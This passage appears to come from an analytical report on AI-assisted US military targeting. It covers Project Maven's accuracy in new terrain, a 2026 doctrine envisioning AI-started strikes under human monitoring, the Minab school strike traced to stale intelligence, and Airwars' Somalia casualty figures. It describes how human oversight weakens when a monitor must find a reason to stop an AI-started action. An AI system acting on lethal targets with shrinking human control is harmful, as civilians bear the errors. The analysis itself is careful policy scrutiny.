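| Psychological harm added | Yes, because the meaning of harm has changed | All cases on which the old and new rules disagree |
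| Tool starts actions it used to suggest | Yes, because its function has changed | Whether operators can stop it in time |

The second row matters because performance can fall sharply in a new place. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme since 2017, began with models that find people and vehicles in drone video. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first generation detected objects with an accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited via The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Legal reviewers who relied on results from familiar terrain would have learned little about how the tool performed elsewhere.

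### The American doctrine of April 2026

The last row of the table now describes a real case. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revised doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting. A human now starts each action, but the chapter describes future systems in which AI would start actions while a human monitors them. It also suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems.

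The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A presidential memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomous weapons.

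That policy, a 2023 directive, requires designs that allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Pentagon officials insist that humans make every lethal decision. But a human who only monitors an action has to find a reason to stop it, rather than a reason to attack, so the strike tends to go ahead if that person is busy. When a human has to start the action, being busy tends to result in no strike.

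### AI support in the Iran war

Lyngaas reports that the United States has used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. The main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence and queues possible targets for commanders. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who once led the command responsible for the war, said the command had built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

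Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes a larger claim from an interview with Palantir's technology chief. The executive said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. On those figures, each target took roughly 6 to 13 person-days to plan in 2003. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about five minutes for each. This is a supplier's account of its own product, and other staff also review targets, but it suggests how little time may remain for judging proportionality.

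On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the investigation blamed a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

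The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The main database still listed the site as a military facility. The reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school on its own.

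This was drift in the most basic sense, since the record was not updated after the place changed. A lower casualty threshold might not have prevented the strike, because if the record shows a military building with no civilians inside, the estimate of civilian deaths can be close enough to zero to pass any threshold. The error came before the weighing, at the stage where a system sorts military targets from civilian ones.

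Some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Each side apparently thought the other was responsible for checking the data. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets. Targeting experts quoted in the NDTV report suggest automatically comparing such intelligence with public sources such as Google Maps.

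As a simple safeguard, a fixed rule could block any strike on a building that nobody has checked against recent images within, say, 90 days. Applying the rule would not require estimating military advantage or agreeing about proportionality. It would slow the campaign, which is a real drawback. A commander could ask for an exception, but someone would then have to look at the age of the evidence.

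### Early AI targeting in Somalia

The Iran investigation concerns one strike. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of a whole campaign in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. Airwars compared its own records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. The counts come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

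| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, lowest estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. Only about nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, were harmful, and the share rose by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points.

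The Pentagon also loosened its rules for strikes in 2017, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). It moved approval away from the White House, let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes, and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Contractors also took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. The looser rules came shortly before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes made under them, which makes the comparison even less clear.

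The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused more deaths. They do weaken the claim that it made strikes safer, since nothing in them suggests a fall in harm, though Maven might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. Its designers also wanted more strikes, as one of the programme's aims was to find more targets faster.

A detector can work as intended and still contribute to harm, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor named Barakat said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an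 arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

To separate the effect of AI from the effect of the rules, investigators would need records showing, for every strike, the rule in force, the estimate of civilian deaths, whether AI helped find the target, and the outcome. They could then compare strikes with and without AI under the same rule and against similar targets. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't make that comparison.
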